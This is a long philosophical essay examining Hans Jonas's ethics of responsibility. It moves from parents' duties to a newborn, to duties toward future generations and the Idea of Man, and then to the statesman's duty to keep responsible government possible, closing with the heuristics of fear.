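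That leaves four possible grounds for the duty: having caused the child's existence, having accepted the role of parent, the child's need, and the adult's power to meet it. We can't tell from an ordinary family which of them matters, because all four are present when the parents are willing and capable. We need cases in which only some of them are present.

Suppose a woman opens her front door on a January night and finds a newborn in a cardboard box. She didn't bring him into the world and has never agreed to look after him, but she may not close the door again. His need and her power are enough to give her a duty, which lasts only as long as he has nobody else. She has to bring him inside, keep him warm and call an ambulance, but she doesn't have to raise him for the next eighteen years, even if she could. If she lived on a remote farm and snow cut it off until March, she would have to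 feed him until March.

Suppose a baby girl's father is in prison abroad and can't send money home. He wanted the child and accepted the role, but he can't have a duty to feed her tonight, because he is unable to. If power were the only ground of duty, he would be in the same moral position as every other prisoner. But unlike them, he ought to try to find someone who can help her, and he ought to go home and do his share when he is released.

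The girl has a neighbour who could easily feed her. While her grandmother is feeding her well, he owes the girl nothing, even if he has plenty of food. If the grandmother collapses and only he can hear the baby crying, he is in the same position as the woman with the cardboard box. If forty neighbours can hear the crying, they are like the twenty people at the pond. Parenthood has the practical advantage of settling in advance who should respond.

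Causing a child to exist matters less to parental duty than one might expect. Adoptive parents owe their child everything that other parents do, and few people think a sperm donor has to bring up a child he helped to conceive. Jonas's implicit pledge is even harder to defend as a general explanation. A woman who gives birth after a rape has not pledged to be the child's mother, though if she is alone with the baby she has to get it help, as anyone would.

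The idea of a pledge fits better when a couple knowingly took the chance of having a child. They are answerable for bringing a helpless being into the world, so they have to make sure that somebody looks after it, even if they don't do so themselves. Farrell reports that Jonas considers natural responsibility irrevocable, but parents who place a baby with a good adoptive family seem to have done what they owed it. They can't leave the baby before somebody else has taken over its care.

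Need and power explain why anyone owes the baby help, while having caused its existence or accepted its care helps to explain why particular people must help first and continue for years. This is awkward for Jonas. If power creates duties, a foundling is a better model than one's own baby, because the woman who finds it at her door is responsible only through her power to help. But her duty ends soon after an ambulance arrives. The lifelong, all-round responsibility that Jonas admires in parents seems to require more than power, unless nobody else can ever take over.

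### Instinct, repayment and exposure

Jonas says that people care for their offspring so spontaneously that they need no moral law to make them do it. A critic could reply that he has found an instinct rather than a duty, and that the instinct is shared by other animals and partial, since parents prefer their own children to other people's. The best answer is that the duty remains when the instinct fails. A mother with postnatal depression may feel nothing for her baby, but she still ought to make sure that somebody feeds it, and the people around her ought to help.

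For Jonas, parenthood is the original case in which a real responsibility and the feeling of responsibility coincide. He thinks that through it nature has "educated us in advance" for responsibilities that no instinct supports. This is a conjecture about psychology, and parental love can also have the opposite effect, as when a father bribes a headteacher to give his daughter another child's place. The example of the foundling helps correct for this, because the woman at the door has no special bond with him and would have the same duty even if her own children were asleep upstairs.

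Parents' duty to feed a baby doesn't depend on what they may get in return. Grown children often do support their parents, and in many societies they are the only support their parents have in old age. But parents also owe care to a baby whom doctors expect to die before her second birthday, and they may not stop feeding a healthy boy on learning that he will emigrate and never write.

Apel made a subtler version of this objection. He helped found discourse ethics, the theory that a norm is valid only if everyone affected could accept it in free argument. Usami reports that Apel denied that the parent's case shows responsibility to be non-reciprocal. He thought that superior power only makes a responsibility actual, and that the obligation itself comes from a principle of universal reciprocity, which people already accept when they argue with one another. Every parent was once a baby with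 the same need, but the girl who will die before she is two will never argue with anybody. Apel could say that other people have to argue on her behalf, and they would surely insist that she receive care. But if asked why, they would probably point to her need, which was Jonas's explanation.

The history of infanticide is more troubling. Many societies have exposed newborns, which means leaving them outdoors to die or for strangers to find. This is hard to explain if anybody who looks at a baby knows what to do. According to Moser, Jonas mentions both prescribed exposure and the sacrifice of firstborn children, and he replies that other demands can drown out the baby's. This is convincing for sacrifice, since parents must have thought their firstborn precious to offer the child to a god. It also fits some cases of exposure. In Sophocles' *Oedipus the King*, a shepherd who has orders to abandon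 the infant Oedipus on a mountain takes pity on him and gives him away.

Jonas's view that a newborn's demand for care is impossible to contradict doesn't fit Aristotle, who recommended in his *Politics* a law against rearing deformed children. Aristotle doesn't write as though he were reluctantly overriding those babies' claim to care. He seems to have thought that they had none. Jonas could reply that Aristotle failed to perceive their claim. But if Jonas says this of everyone who disagrees, no historical evidence could count against him. He would do better to say that Aristotle was wrong about these babies, as he was about slavery, and to give up the idea that the truth is obvious to everyone who looks.

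### Reproduction and the work of mothers

Around 1970, the American bioethicist Leon Kass objected to Jonas that *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), Jonas's book on what distinguishes living things, gave no proper account of reproduction. Kass's student Jeff Weiss had raised the objection in class. Kass recalled, in a passage Farrell quotes, that Jonas called it the most serious objection anyone had made to his account and gave two explanations for the omission. First, an animal doesn't have to reproduce to be alive. Even a sterile animal, or the last member of its species on a desert island, is fully alive. Second, Jonas said he had still been too much under the influence of Heidegger, who saw life mainly as a lonely project in the face of death.

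Jonas never rewrote the book, but Farrell finds part of the missing account in a later essay on economics. There Jonas argues that economic life would not exist without care for offspring, since individuals with only themselves to feed could make do from day to day. Farrell still considers the omission a gap in the foundations, because Jonas's ethics relies on parenthood and his theory of life hardly prepares for it. The gap matters less for the argument about the newborn, because that argument applies to a baby who already exists, however the baby came into being.

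A feminist critic could object that Jonas, by starting with the newborn's breathing, skips the nine months in which the child depended on one woman's body and nobody could take over from her. He also says much more about why someone must care for the baby than about who does the caring. The best defence of his starting point is that, from birth, fathers, grandparents and strangers can all do most of the work. Basing responsibility on pregnancy would have made it look like a matter for women alone.

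This defence explains why Jonas starts at birth, but not what caring for a newborn involves. Moser recalls that Simone de Beauvoir, the French existentialist, classed infant care as a mere process of life rather than an exercise of freedom. Care ethicists, who put relationships of care at the centre of morality, have since given this work the recognition it deserves. Moser says that Jonas had a different aim, and that his infant is a metaphor for everything vulnerable that cannot speak for itself. She is probably right, but a real infant also needs practical care, such as feeding every three hours.

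### Levinas and Kittay

Two other philosophers also put a one-way claim at the centre of ethics, and they differ from Jonas in opposite directions. Emmanuel Levinas (1906–1995), a French philosopher who, like Jonas, had studied with Husserl and Heidegger, argued in *Totality and Infinity* (1961) that another person's face confronts me with a command not to kill. On his view, I am responsible for that person before I agree to anything, and my responsibility doesn't depend on getting the same in return. This is close to Moser's reading of Jonas, in which the weak become the authority to whom the powerful must justify themselves.

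For Levinas, however, the other person can be a healthy adult who is stronger than I am, so their claim on me doesn't depend on my having more power. He refuses to derive that claim from any theory of what exists, so he doesn't need to get from an "is" to an "ought", and the tapeworm example doesn't count against his view. The drawback is that responsibility then has no clear limit, since everyone I meet has a claim on me. Jonas can at least explain why the baby in the box is the concern of the woman at the door tonight and a baby in another town isn't.

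The American philosopher Eva Feder Kittay starts from the work of care. In *Love's Labor* (1999), she draws on her life with her daughter Sesha, who has severe cognitive disabilities and will always need care. Sesha's case answers the objection about repayment better than any newborn's, because nobody can expect her to repay the care she receives. It also shows that dependence can last a lifetime, although most newborns, whom Jonas takes as his model, grow out of it.

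Kittay calls looking after people who can't look after themselves "dependency work", and points out that those who do it become dependent on others. A mother who is up all night with a baby can't easily earn a living, and she may have to rely on a partner who can leave her or an employer who can dismiss her. She has almost complete power over the baby but very little over anyone else. Jonas's captain was in a similar position when his millionaire passenger threatened to sack him.

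Jonas focuses on the baby and the adult in charge, so he tends to ask only what the adult owes. Kittay also asks what other people owe the adult. Her model is the doula, a woman who looks after a new mother so that the mother can look after her child. Jonas could accept this without changing his principle. If the baby's safety depends on the mother, and her ability to protect it depends on her partner, employer or government, then they have power over the baby too. By his own reasoning, they are responsible for the baby even if they never see it.

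## From the newborn to people who do not yet exist

If the woman closes the door on the baby in the cardboard box, she wrongs a particular person who already exists. But if the would-be ancestors of a girl who might be born in 2200 have no children, she will never exist to be cold or hungry, and nobody will have been deprived of a life. Jonas accepts that what does not exist has no claim to exist, so he can't extend the argument about the newborn to future people just by adding a few generations.

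### Two duties

We may have duties to the people who live after us, and also a duty to ensure that somebody does. The first kind is much easier to explain. Suppose a factory owner buries leaking drums of solvent in a field, and forty years later a four-year-old living on the site falls ill. He has harmed her, and it is no excuse that she wasn't alive when he buried the drums. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg, whom Tiarsmith quotes, says that future people have rights against us because of the interests they are sure to have once they exist. He calls these rights contingent because they depend on those people coming into being. But he can find no interest they have in coming into being.

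Tiarsmith thinks that anyone who stops there faces a paradox. We fail in our duty to later generations if we leave them a depleted world, but if we deplete it so thoroughly that they never exist, we have failed nobody. He concludes that a theory of what we owe future people has to begin by asking whether there ought to be any.

In *Philosophical Essays*, Jonas says that every idea of obligation used to take the presence of human beings in the world as a given, and that this presence has now become an object of obligation itself. He wants to preserve "the existence of mere candidates for a moral order", and he says that the generations ought to go on even if immorality always outweighs morality. So he can't be arguing that future people ought to exist because they will be happy or behave well.

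### From purpose to value

Jonas first tried to derive the duty in his essay on economics. From the claim that economic life depends on care for offspring, he concluded that economic activity must not destroy the possibility of future economic life. Tiarsmith objects that twenty male sailors shipwrecked on an island could divide up the land and trade with one another, although none of them will ever have children there. Even if every economy did provide for offspring, we would still have to ask why there should be economies.

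The main argument, in the 1979 book, starts from life itself:

1. Living things have purposes of their own.
2. The capacity to have purposes is good in itself, so it is better that beings with purposes exist than that none do.
3. Whatever is good in itself ought to exist.
4. If such a good comes within the power of someone who can recognise it, that person ought to preserve it.
5. Human beings can recognise it, and because they are free to choose their purposes they are also its highest form.
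6. Technology has put the survival of humanity within human power.
7. So human beings ought to make sure that humanity continues.

Jonas starts so far back because he thinks values people create by choosing can't bind them. Someone who makes a New Year's resolution can later release herself from it. If humanity's survival mattered only because we want it, a generation that stopped wanting it would be free to end humanity. So, as Theis explains, Jonas changes Leibniz's question of why there is something rather than nothing into the question of whether there *ought* to be something.

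Step 1 relies on Jonas's philosophy of biology, which Toya (戸谷, 2015) sets out in *未来世代への責任と傷つきやすさ*. An organism must constantly replace the matter it consists of or die, so its existence is always at risk, and it acts to keep itself alive. A candle flame also uses up wax, but it doesn't seek more, whereas a bacterium swims towards sugar. A biologist may prefer to explain the swimming by chemistry alone. Jonas replies that anyone who argues against the reality of purposes is pursuing a purpose by doing so. This is a good reply about people, but it doesn't settle whether a bacterium has purposes.

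Once a being has purposes, other things can be good or bad for it. In this sense, Jonas can say that nature contains values because it contains purposes. But sugar is good only *for* the bacterium, just as the host's body is good for the tapeworm. Jonas needs step 2 to get from "good for the bacterium" to "good".

The argument depends mostly on step 2, which Jonas doesn't derive from anything more basic. In a passage that *Responsibility* quotes, he calls it an "ontological axiom", a first principle about what exists, and says that having purposes is "infinitely superior" to having none. He does offer two considerations in its favour.

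One argument is that only existing things can have value, so nothingness can be neither good nor bad. Jonas infers that the mere possibility of value gives existence an "absolute preferability to nothingness" (quoted in *Responsibility to Others in the Future*). But the possibility of value comes with the possibility of things going badly. A bank account makes it possible to have savings but also debts, so we can't say that a person with an account is better off than a person without one until we know the balance.

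Jonas also considers people who deny that purposes are good, such as someone who seeks nirvana, understood as release from all striving. He objects that this person still has a purpose, which is to be free of purposes. That's true, but it isn't a contradiction. A committee can meet to vote on dissolving itself without showing that committees ought to go on for ever. Toya reports a similar doubt from the German philosopher Vittorio Hösle, who asks how the goodness of life is supposed to follow from its having purposes, even if nobody can consistently deny that it has them.

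The word "infinitely" is a further problem. Suppose a world's only inhabitant is a fox with its leg in a trap. The fox has a purpose, but it will never achieve it. By Jonas's axiom this world is infinitely better than one with no life in it, which is hard to believe. Tiarsmith raises a related objection about human beings, that they need the capacity to choose purposes for a murder as much as for a rescue, and suggests that the capacity may be valuable only as a means. This doesn't refute Jonas, since something can be good even though people misuse it. But then we have to weigh the good against the misuse, and Jonas wanted an axiom that would make this unnecessary.

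The later steps have a different problem in that they seem to prove too much. If every living thing with a purpose ought to exist, a course of antibiotics destroys billions of things that ought to exist. Jonas partly accepts this wide scope and thinks we ought to save the great whales for their own sake. As Tiarsmith reads him, we have to answer only for species that *our* actions threaten, and human beings come first because their freedom is the most developed form of purpose and also the form most able to destroy itself. This ranking is sensible, but Jonas needs a reason why more freedom means more value, and the axiom alone doesn't provide one.

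### The Idea of Man

Even if the argument succeeded, it wouldn't show whom we owe the duty to. The people who will be born because we fulfil it had no claim to be born, so we can't owe it to them. Jonas answers that, strictly speaking, we owe it to "the Idea of Man" and not to any future individual.

People often act as if they owe something to an idea. A teacher may work to keep a dying language alive because she thinks it is worth speaking and that somebody should speak it. She isn't doing it for particular future speakers, whom she can't name and who may never exist. Similarly, Jonas thinks something about being human makes it right for there to be human beings, whoever they turn out to be.

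He is less clear about what this something is. The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher complained in 1983 that the concept was obscure. *Responsibility to Others in the Future* proposes that the Idea of Man is the idea of a being capable of responsibility, which fits what Jonas wrote in 1992. He argued then that human beings are the only beings we know of who can take responsibility, and that this capacity obliges them to make sure others have it after them. On this reading, later generations must be alive and also free to act for the sake of something other than their own interests, so a population kept docile by drugs would not count, even if it was contented. Jonas avoids basing the duty on a right to happiness because he thinks happiness is too uncertain a concept.

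The 1992 argument also has a gap. If responsibility matters because vulnerable beings need looking after, that is no reason to bring more vulnerable beings into the world. A town needs a fire brigade because it has fires, but if the fires stopped for good, it wouldn't have to keep recruiting firefighters just to have some. Jonas therefore has to say that responsibility is valuable for its own sake, and he does. He believes it adds a value of a higher kind to everything that existed before, and that we recognise this intuitively. Tiarsmith notes that Jonas admits this is not a proof, and rejects the argument for that reason.

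It also isn't obvious that only humans can bear responsibility. *Responsibility to Others in the Future* objects that Jonas never explains why other living things lack the freedom that responsibility requires. If elephants turned out to have it, their survival would keep responsibility in the world even after the last human had died. Jonas would presumably not consider that enough.

### The non-identity problem

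Owing the duty to an idea has one advantage. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that our choices affect which people will exist as well as how they will live. Suppose a country must choose between burning its fuel quickly and conserving it. The choice changes where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. A child conceived a month later comes from a different egg and sperm, so it is a different child. After two hundred years, there may be nobody alive who would have existed under the other policy.

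Suppose the country burns the fuel, and Clara is born there in 2230. The summers are dangerous and food is expensive, but she is glad to be alive. If the country had conserved its fuel, she would never have been born, and neither would anyone else her age. So the policy hasn't made any of them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Most people still think the policy was wrong, and the non-identity problem is the problem of explaining why. The girl who lived above the solvent drums doesn't raise this difficulty, since she would probably have been born anyway.

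Tiarsmith argues that Jonas avoids the problem because he doesn't have to attribute rights or wishes to people who don't exist. This is right about both extinction and the drugged population. If there are no people, nobody is worse off, but nobody fulfils the Idea of Man either, so Jonas can still say something has gone wrong. The drugged people may owe their existence to whoever introduced the drugs, and they may be perfectly satisfied, but Jonas's complaint doesn't depend on comparing their lives with better lives they could have had.

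Clara is a harder case for him. She is free and can take responsibility for others, so her generation fulfils the Idea of Man as well as a richer one would have. The duty to ensure that there are people therefore gives us no reason to condemn the policy that made her summers dangerous. Jonas does say that later people will have a right to accuse us if we ruin the world for them, but he reasons that they will exist in any case. Someone was certain to live there, but without the policy it would not have been Clara.

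Parfit suggested a principle that doesn't refer to particular people. If the same number of people will live whatever we do, it is worse if those who live are worse off than the people who could have lived instead. I see nothing in Jonas's theory that rules this principle out, but if he adopted it, he would need to judge how well future people live, not just whether they are capable of responsibility.

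### An idea in place of a child

If someone swapped the baby in the cardboard box for another, it would not comfort the woman that there was still a baby, because she is looking after this particular one. But any generation of free and responsible people would satisfy the Idea of Man equally well. This lets Jonas escape the non-identity problem, but it also makes his duty to the future unlike care for a newborn in this respect.

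Jonas could bring the case of the newborn closer to that of future people by appealing to humanity as a whole. He describes the newborn as already there but not yet able to keep itself alive. Similarly, humanity exists now, and its future depends on people living now. The duty would then concern something that already exists, rather than people who don't exist yet. But humanity isn't an organism. Each of us may want to live, and many of us want children, but it doesn't follow that there is a further being, humanity, that wants to continue. If everybody stopped wanting children, nothing would be striving to keep the species going.

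Caring about humanity can also conflict with caring about the people in front of us. Wolff, who pointed out that Jonas's imperative doesn't explain why we should save a child from a burning house before a painting, also imagines that the person trapped in the house is Adolf Hitler in 1942. Wolff uses this case to show that it isn't absurd to let the fate of humanity affect whom we rescue. That seems right about Hitler, but it is wrong to stop and work out what an ordinary child's survival would do for humanity before rescuing the child.

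A more practical problem is who would have to carry out the duty. With 8 billion people alive, no childless couple endangers humanity, and Jonas addresses his imperative to public policy, so he isn't telling anyone to have a baby. But if 300 people were left on earth, humanity could continue only if some of the women had children, and some of them might not want to. The Idea of Man doesn't explain why the others may not force them. The explanation has to come from what the others owe these women as individuals.

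### Keeping the ethics without the metaphysics

Tiarsmith doubts that Jonas needed metaphysics. If an unforeseen comet wiped out humanity, something that ought to exist would be gone, just as it would if we destroyed ourselves. But someone would have done wrong only in the second case. Tiarsmith concludes that what matters is whether people may act in certain ways, which is a question for ethics.

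This is right about blame, but it doesn't settle what we should want to happen. Tiarsmith accepts that if astronomers predicted the comet a hundred years ahead, people would have a duty to try to stop it. They could also have no more children, so that nobody would be alive for it to kill. If that solution is unacceptable, humanity's survival must matter for some reason beyond the harm to the comet's victims. Jonas was looking for this reason, though one needn't call it metaphysical.

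Dietrich Böhler, who works in discourse ethics, tries to justify the duty to preserve humanity without a theory of value. He says that anyone who argues relies on there being other people to argue with, so no one can consistently argue against preserving humanity. Toya objects that avoiding a contradiction is a poorer motive than seeing that a life is good. The argument also has a logical difficulty, because I can rely on having someone to argue with today without relying on anyone arguing in a thousand years.

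Wolff (2009), in *Responsibility in an Era of Modern Technology and Nihilism, Part 1*, gives up on proving the duty. He thinks Jonas's attempts to find a foundation for ethics fail, and he starts instead from a myth Jonas told in several of his writings. In it, God gave up his power when he created the world and left his own fate to whatever happened there. When human beings appeared, the divine became aware of itself, and it has watched what they do in suspense ever since, unable to intervene. Jonas didn't offer this as knowledge, but he thought people who have given up hope of knowing about such things may still reflect on what they mean.

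Wolff calls his reading "non-foundational", because the myth gives readers a way of seeing human action as important without proving that it is. He adds that the example of the newborn seems to bypass the long metaphysical argument of Jonas's book, since people see what they have to do for a baby without a theory of value. He suggests that Auschwitz is the negative counterpart, because nobody needs a theory to see the evil in it. The Dutch philosopher Hans Achterhuis had already proposed a similar reading, in which Jonas tries to persuade people by every available means, including images that appeal to their emotions.

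This would not have satisfied Jonas, who thought, as Wolff acknowledges, that people can have a duty without feeling it. A story can't show someone who remains unmoved by it that he is mistaken. But Wolff gives up less than he might seem to, because Jonas's metaphysics can't show him this either, and Toya notes that Jonas himself described his theory as only one option.

The more serious weakness of the non-foundational reading is that its two clearest examples are about people who exist or existed. They make it obvious that we must not abandon or murder anyone, but not that there ought to be more people. In the myth, God's fate depends on people, which is a reason to want more of them. It is unclear what remains of that reason for readers who don't believe in God.

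### A gentle extinction

Most ways humanity might end would kill people already alive or make the last generations miserable. A nuclear war would be a terrible wrong whether or not we accept Jonas's Idea of Man. To see what Jonas adds, we need a case without victims. Suppose every adult on earth freely decides not to have children, and the last generation plans well for its old age and dies in comfort. The philosopher Jan Narveson, whom Tiarsmith criticises, holds that whether there are people in the future is a matter of preference, not morality. Jonas would say that the last generation had failed in its first duty.

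Jonas's argument can't refute Narveson, because anyone who agrees with Narveson will reject step 2. But many people who find the axiom incredible would accept a weaker premise, that it is good for there to be beings who can understand the world and look after one another, provided that their lives are not mostly wretched. That would give the last generation a reason to have children. Tiarsmith would reply that such an intuition justifies no more than a preference does. This seems too strict, since we can't prove that agony is bad either. But disagreement about the premise does count against it. Nearly everyone would pick up the baby on the doorstep, whereas thoughtful people are divided about the gentle extinction, so we should be less sure of our view of it.

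The weaker premise also supports a weaker duty than the one Jonas wanted. It doesn't require us to keep humanity going no matter how miserable people become. It also doesn't make human survival infinitely valuable, so we have to weigh survival against what we owe to people alive now. A generation might well have to give up a good deal of comfort so that others can follow it, but it would be much harder to justify forcing a woman to have a child.

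## The statesman as a second model

If a generation has to give up some comfort for its successors, somebody has to decide how much. No household can decide that for a whole country, and a parent's care for one baby is a poor guide to looking after millions of strangers. In the fourth chapter of his book, Jonas adds a second model, the statesman, meaning any person or council that governs a whole community.

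Jonas pairs parents with statesmen because parents choose their responsibility least and statesmen choose theirs most freely. He expects whatever such different cases share to show what responsibility essentially is. The method is sensible, but the shared features belong to the fullest kind of responsibility, which Jonas calls total, and not to every kind. Ship's captains and doctors fall between the two extremes and are certainly responsible for people, yet they lack these features.

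### Asking for the job

Most responsibilities come with a power that somebody already has. A woman who finds a baby on her doorstep can already save him or let him die. A statesman starts without power and seeks it to take charge of the country's welfare. Jonas knows politicians also like fame and giving orders, but he thinks a genuine statesman wants people to be able to say that he used his power over them for their good.

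Jonas's example is Winston Churchill, who became prime minister in May 1940, when Britain's position was nearly desperate. By his own account, Churchill went to bed that night convinced that the right man had the job, and slept soundly. Jonas points out that Churchill could have been wrong about himself. If so, posterity would have found him guilty, and his sincerity would have been no excuse. Nobody can have a duty to seize such a task just because he feels certain he is the best person for it. Other people will suffer if he is mistaken, and by taking the job he keeps out somebody who might have done it better. He has to take that moral risk on himself. But once he has the job, he is no more free to neglect it than a parent is to neglect a child.

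This seems to conflict with the case of the passenger who ought to take the wheel when the captain collapses, but her situation differs from Churchill's. She is the only person on board who can steer, and the others will soon see whether she can. Churchill had a rival in Lord Halifax, and nobody could test either man in advance.

### What parents and statesmen share

The first shared feature is totality, meaning that the responsibility covers the whole life of those in one's care, from "naked existence to the highest interests", as Jonas puts it. A mother offered a better job in another city has to consider how the move would affect her daughter's health, schooling and friendships, as well as the family's income. A government planning a dam has to consider the villages it would flood as well as the electricity it would produce. Jonas recalls Aristotle's remark that the state came into existence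 to make life possible and continues to exist to make a good life possible.

The responsibilities of parents and statesmen overlap, because parents bring up future citizens, and the state makes children go to school and can protect them from their parents. Jonas grants that a ruler who calls himself the father of his people treats them as minors, but he says this isn't essential to politics. The idea of totality sets no limit on a government's business, however, and Jokubaitis (2021) argues in *Hans Jonas’ Vision of Responsible Politics for the Technological Civilization* that Jonas ends up defending total government control.

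The second feature is continuity. Neither parents nor governments can suspend their care for a month, because the needs don't stop. Jonas thinks it matters more that they must see each decision as part of a longer history. A doctor's responsibility starts and ends with the treatment, but a father who remembers that a dog bit his son when the boy was four will introduce him slowly to the neighbour's puppy. Similarly, a new government may compensate farmers whom an earlier one evicted, because it has inherited its predecessors' wrongs along with their achievements.

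The third feature is concern with the future. A doctor also thinks about tomorrow's temperature chart, but parents and statesmen are responsible for a future they can't foresee, since the people in their care will make their own decisions. Jonas concludes that they can't determine this future and should prepare for it by keeping options open. A father may give his fifteen-year-old a clothing allowance and let her waste some of it. A government may keep a valley free of buildings so that a later government can decide whether it needs a reservoir there.

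The carer's ultimate concern is something he won't be able to answer for. This sounds paradoxical only if we confuse two senses of responsibility, the duty to care for someone and accountability for what is done. Parents have a duty to make their daughter capable of what she does at forty, but they aren't accountable for it.

### Where the comparison weakens

Jonas admits large differences between the parent and the statesman. Parenthood is a natural relation, whether or not the parents wanted a child, while a statesman's office is highly artificial. A mother knows her daughter as an individual, but a minister who sets the state pension has never met most pensioners and ought to ignore who they are. The same behaviour can therefore be good in one role and bad in the other. A father may buy shoes for only his own children, but a minister who sends extra public money to his cousin's town is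 corrupt.

The statesman comes from among the people he governs. Parents create their child, whereas a political community exists before its leader and has formed him. Jonas therefore describes the statesman as the son of his country rather than its father. He owes something to earlier generations, to his contemporaries and to people still to come. He also shares the public's needs, whereas parents can help a baby only because they no longer share its helplessness.

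The most important difference from the newborn is that citizens can feed themselves, and Jonas says they could manage without the statesman if necessary. That removes much of what made the newborn's case convincing. Jonas replies that public business doesn't take care of itself and somebody has to make decisions. This is true of flood defences, for example, but it shows that people need a government, not that they need this particular leader.

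Jonas uses a term from Roman law, *negotiorum gestio*, for the way a statesman takes charge. It means looking after somebody's affairs without instructions, as when a neighbour mends a burst pipe in an empty house. The neighbour has to act in the owner's interest and hand the house back when she returns. A country's citizens, however, are present throughout, so a leader has much less excuse for not asking them.

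### A child grows up, a country does not

Bringing up a child has a definite goal, which is an independent person who can take responsibility, and it has a definite end. Jonas notes that parents can't postpone this end until they are satisfied, because nature limits the years they have. Even a young man who still can't keep a promise has grown up and is now responsible himself, and his parents can only ask whether they did their job well.

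Most parents can aim to make themselves unnecessary, but not those whose child will always need care, as Eva Feder Kittay's daughter Sesha does. These parents can still leave the child as much choice as possible.

A political community has nothing like adulthood ahead of it. Every society has always contained people of all ages, and adults have always run it. Jonas mocks the idea that early peoples were the children of the human race. Palaeolithic hunters lived in hard conditions, and humanity would not have survived if they had behaved like children. He accepts that a newly founded state can be "young" in the sense of inexperienced, but not that history is leading a people towards a finished form. A politician in the Rome of the kings who announced that the city was destined to rule the Mediterranean would rightly have seemed mad. Only later historians could see the beginnings of an empire.

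A parent may reasonably make most decisions for a six-year-old and hand them over later. A statesman governs adults from his first day in office, so he has to leave room for their judgement all along. He can't claim to be raising a nation and promise it freedom once it matures. He also can't finish the job, as a parent usually can, because the community will still need governing after his term ends. Somebody else has to be able to take over.

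### Keeping statesmanship possible

Jonas reaches the same conclusion from the fact that political events don't follow a plan, and his example is Lenin. Lenin took his goal from Marxist theory, but he couldn't learn from it when to act, and it hadn't led anyone to expect the revolution to begin in a country with as little industry as Russia. He saw his chance in 1917 and took it. According to the theory, socialism would follow full industrialisation under capitalism, but in Russia the socialists had to build the industry themselves. If the theory had been a reliable guide, a clerk could have looked up each step. Jonas doesn't think governing can become routine, so he rejects Lenin's hope that a washerwoman might one day run the state after finishing her work.

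Since surprises will continue, a community will always need people who can judge a new situation for themselves. Jonas infers that a statesman must not block the source of such people. Neither his goal nor his way of reaching it may turn possible successors into lackeys or automatons. More generally, anyone with total responsibility must make sure that responsible action will still be possible after him. Jonas says this principle isn't empty, because people can deliberately break it. A mother who makes every decision for her son until he is thirty also breaks it, even if he is healthy and has money in the bank.

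If somebody invented a perfect plan, the argument from surprises would no longer work. Jonas would still object, because he thinks the possibility of responsibility has to be preserved for its own sake, but that objection depends on his disputed theory of value. The argument from surprises doesn't depend on that theory, because anyone who wants a country to do well has a reason to want people there who can notice when it isn't. Of the duties to the future that Jonas proposes, this one is probably the easiest to accept without his metaphysics.

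### Two presidents

Suppose Marta and Viktor each govern a country for ten years. In both countries, infant deaths fall from 40 to 20 per 1,000 births, incomes rise by the same amount, and the president retires popular. Marta keeps courts that twice overturn her decrees, an audit office that finds waste in her hospital programme, and an opposition that runs several cities. Viktor dismisses the judges, closes the audit office and promotes only people who agree with him.

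On the day Marta and Viktor retire, their citizens are equally healthy and rich. By Jonas's principle, Viktor has still failed in his duty, just as the family man at the casino acted irresponsibly even if he won. The difference may show later, if the pipes in the new hospitals turn out to be poisoning patients. Marta's successor will probably hear about it from an auditor or a rival, while Viktor's will have to rely on officials who have spent ten years learning to report good news.

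If Viktor trained an able and independent heir, that would be better than leaving only lackeys, but the country would then depend on one man being right. Jonas wants the community as a whole to remain a source of new statesmen. He states the duty in terms of people, so the case for institutions such as courts and audit offices goes beyond his principle, but only slightly, since people can't easily learn independent judgement where nobody may contradict the president.

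Viktor could also say that his people are used to the system and don't complain. Jonas answers this in his remarks on technology. He accepts that human beings may be able to adapt to almost anything, but thinks it would be irresponsible to rely on this, because we first have to ask what they *ought* to get used to.

Viktor would be harder to answer if he said that he had no time for judges while children were dying. In this example he would be wrong, because Marta did equally well with judges, but real leaders can't make that comparison when they decide. Jonas himself puts humanity's survival before its living well, and many people forced to choose between starving and ten years without courts would choose to eat. At most, one could then require that Viktor's emergency powers expire on a fixed date and that someone else decide whether to renew them.

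Marta's choice also has a drawback, since her successors might use their freedom to close her hospitals, just as a well-brought-up son might waste his inheritance. Jonas has to accept this, because a duty to keep options open can't cover only the options one likes. But her successors have the same duty, so they must not abolish the courts.

### How far ahead

In Jonas's account, rulers in the ancient world prepared mainly for the next generation, which they expected to live much as they did. Philosophers judged a constitution largely by how long it would last. Jonas thinks we can calculate more about the future than people then could, but they could count on customs, resources and techniques staying roughly the same, while we can be sure that most things will change.

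Jonas therefore distinguishes two horizons. Within the nearer one, governments can make rough forecasts, such as the effects of a tax cut. Writing in 1979, he mentions projections of energy supplies for 1995 and 2000, and development plans in newly independent countries that cover two generations or more. Beyond that, nobody can calculate the cumulative effects of present actions. He thinks we can know only that some may escape our control and that they could be large enough to decide the fate of humanity.

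Jonas sets no date at which political responsibility stops, so it reaches much further than any plan. No minister knows what people will need in 2500, but she can still avoid leaving them a society in which nobody can think or act independently. To that extent, she can act on the duty to keep statesmanship possible even for very distant people.

It works only for mistakes that later people can correct. If Marta had approved a new crop that spread across the continent and permanently destroyed the soil, her auditors might have found the damage quickly, but neither they nor her successors could have undone it.

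## Caution when everything is at stake

Marta's auditors can't save a country from an irreversible mistake, so she has to judge the new crop before anyone plants it. She will have several forecasts, which will probably disagree. Jonas wrote the second chapter of his book for decisions like this. He advises using fear to find out what there is to lose, giving more weight to a bad forecast than to a good one, and never gambling with the existence or the essence of humanity.

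### What fear can teach

Jonas calls the first part the heuristics of fear, a method for discovering what we value. "We know much sooner what we do not want than what we want," he writes, in a passage quoted in *The Heuristics of Fear* (Franzini Tibaldeo, 2015). For example, villagers may find out how much they care about their river only when a company applies to divert it.

The method helps us work out what counts as *genuine* human life, which Jonas's imperative left open. He has no ready definition, but if the thought of the docile, drugged population repels us even though nobody in it suffers, we learn that we value something besides contentment. In his preface (included in the University of Vienna extracts), Jonas says that only a foreseen distortion of man gives us the concept of man we have to protect. Imagined losses therefore supply some of the content of the Idea of Man, to which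 he thinks we have a duty to ensure humanity's survival.

This kind of fear takes effort. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes built his politics on the fear of violent death, which comes naturally, but hardly anyone fears what may happen to strangers in 2300. Jonas therefore says we must both picture the remote effects of a technology as vividly as the forecasts allow and let that picture affect us. According to a passage in the Claremont Review of Books, we must "educate our soul" for this, or the forecasts will remain "food for idle curiosity".

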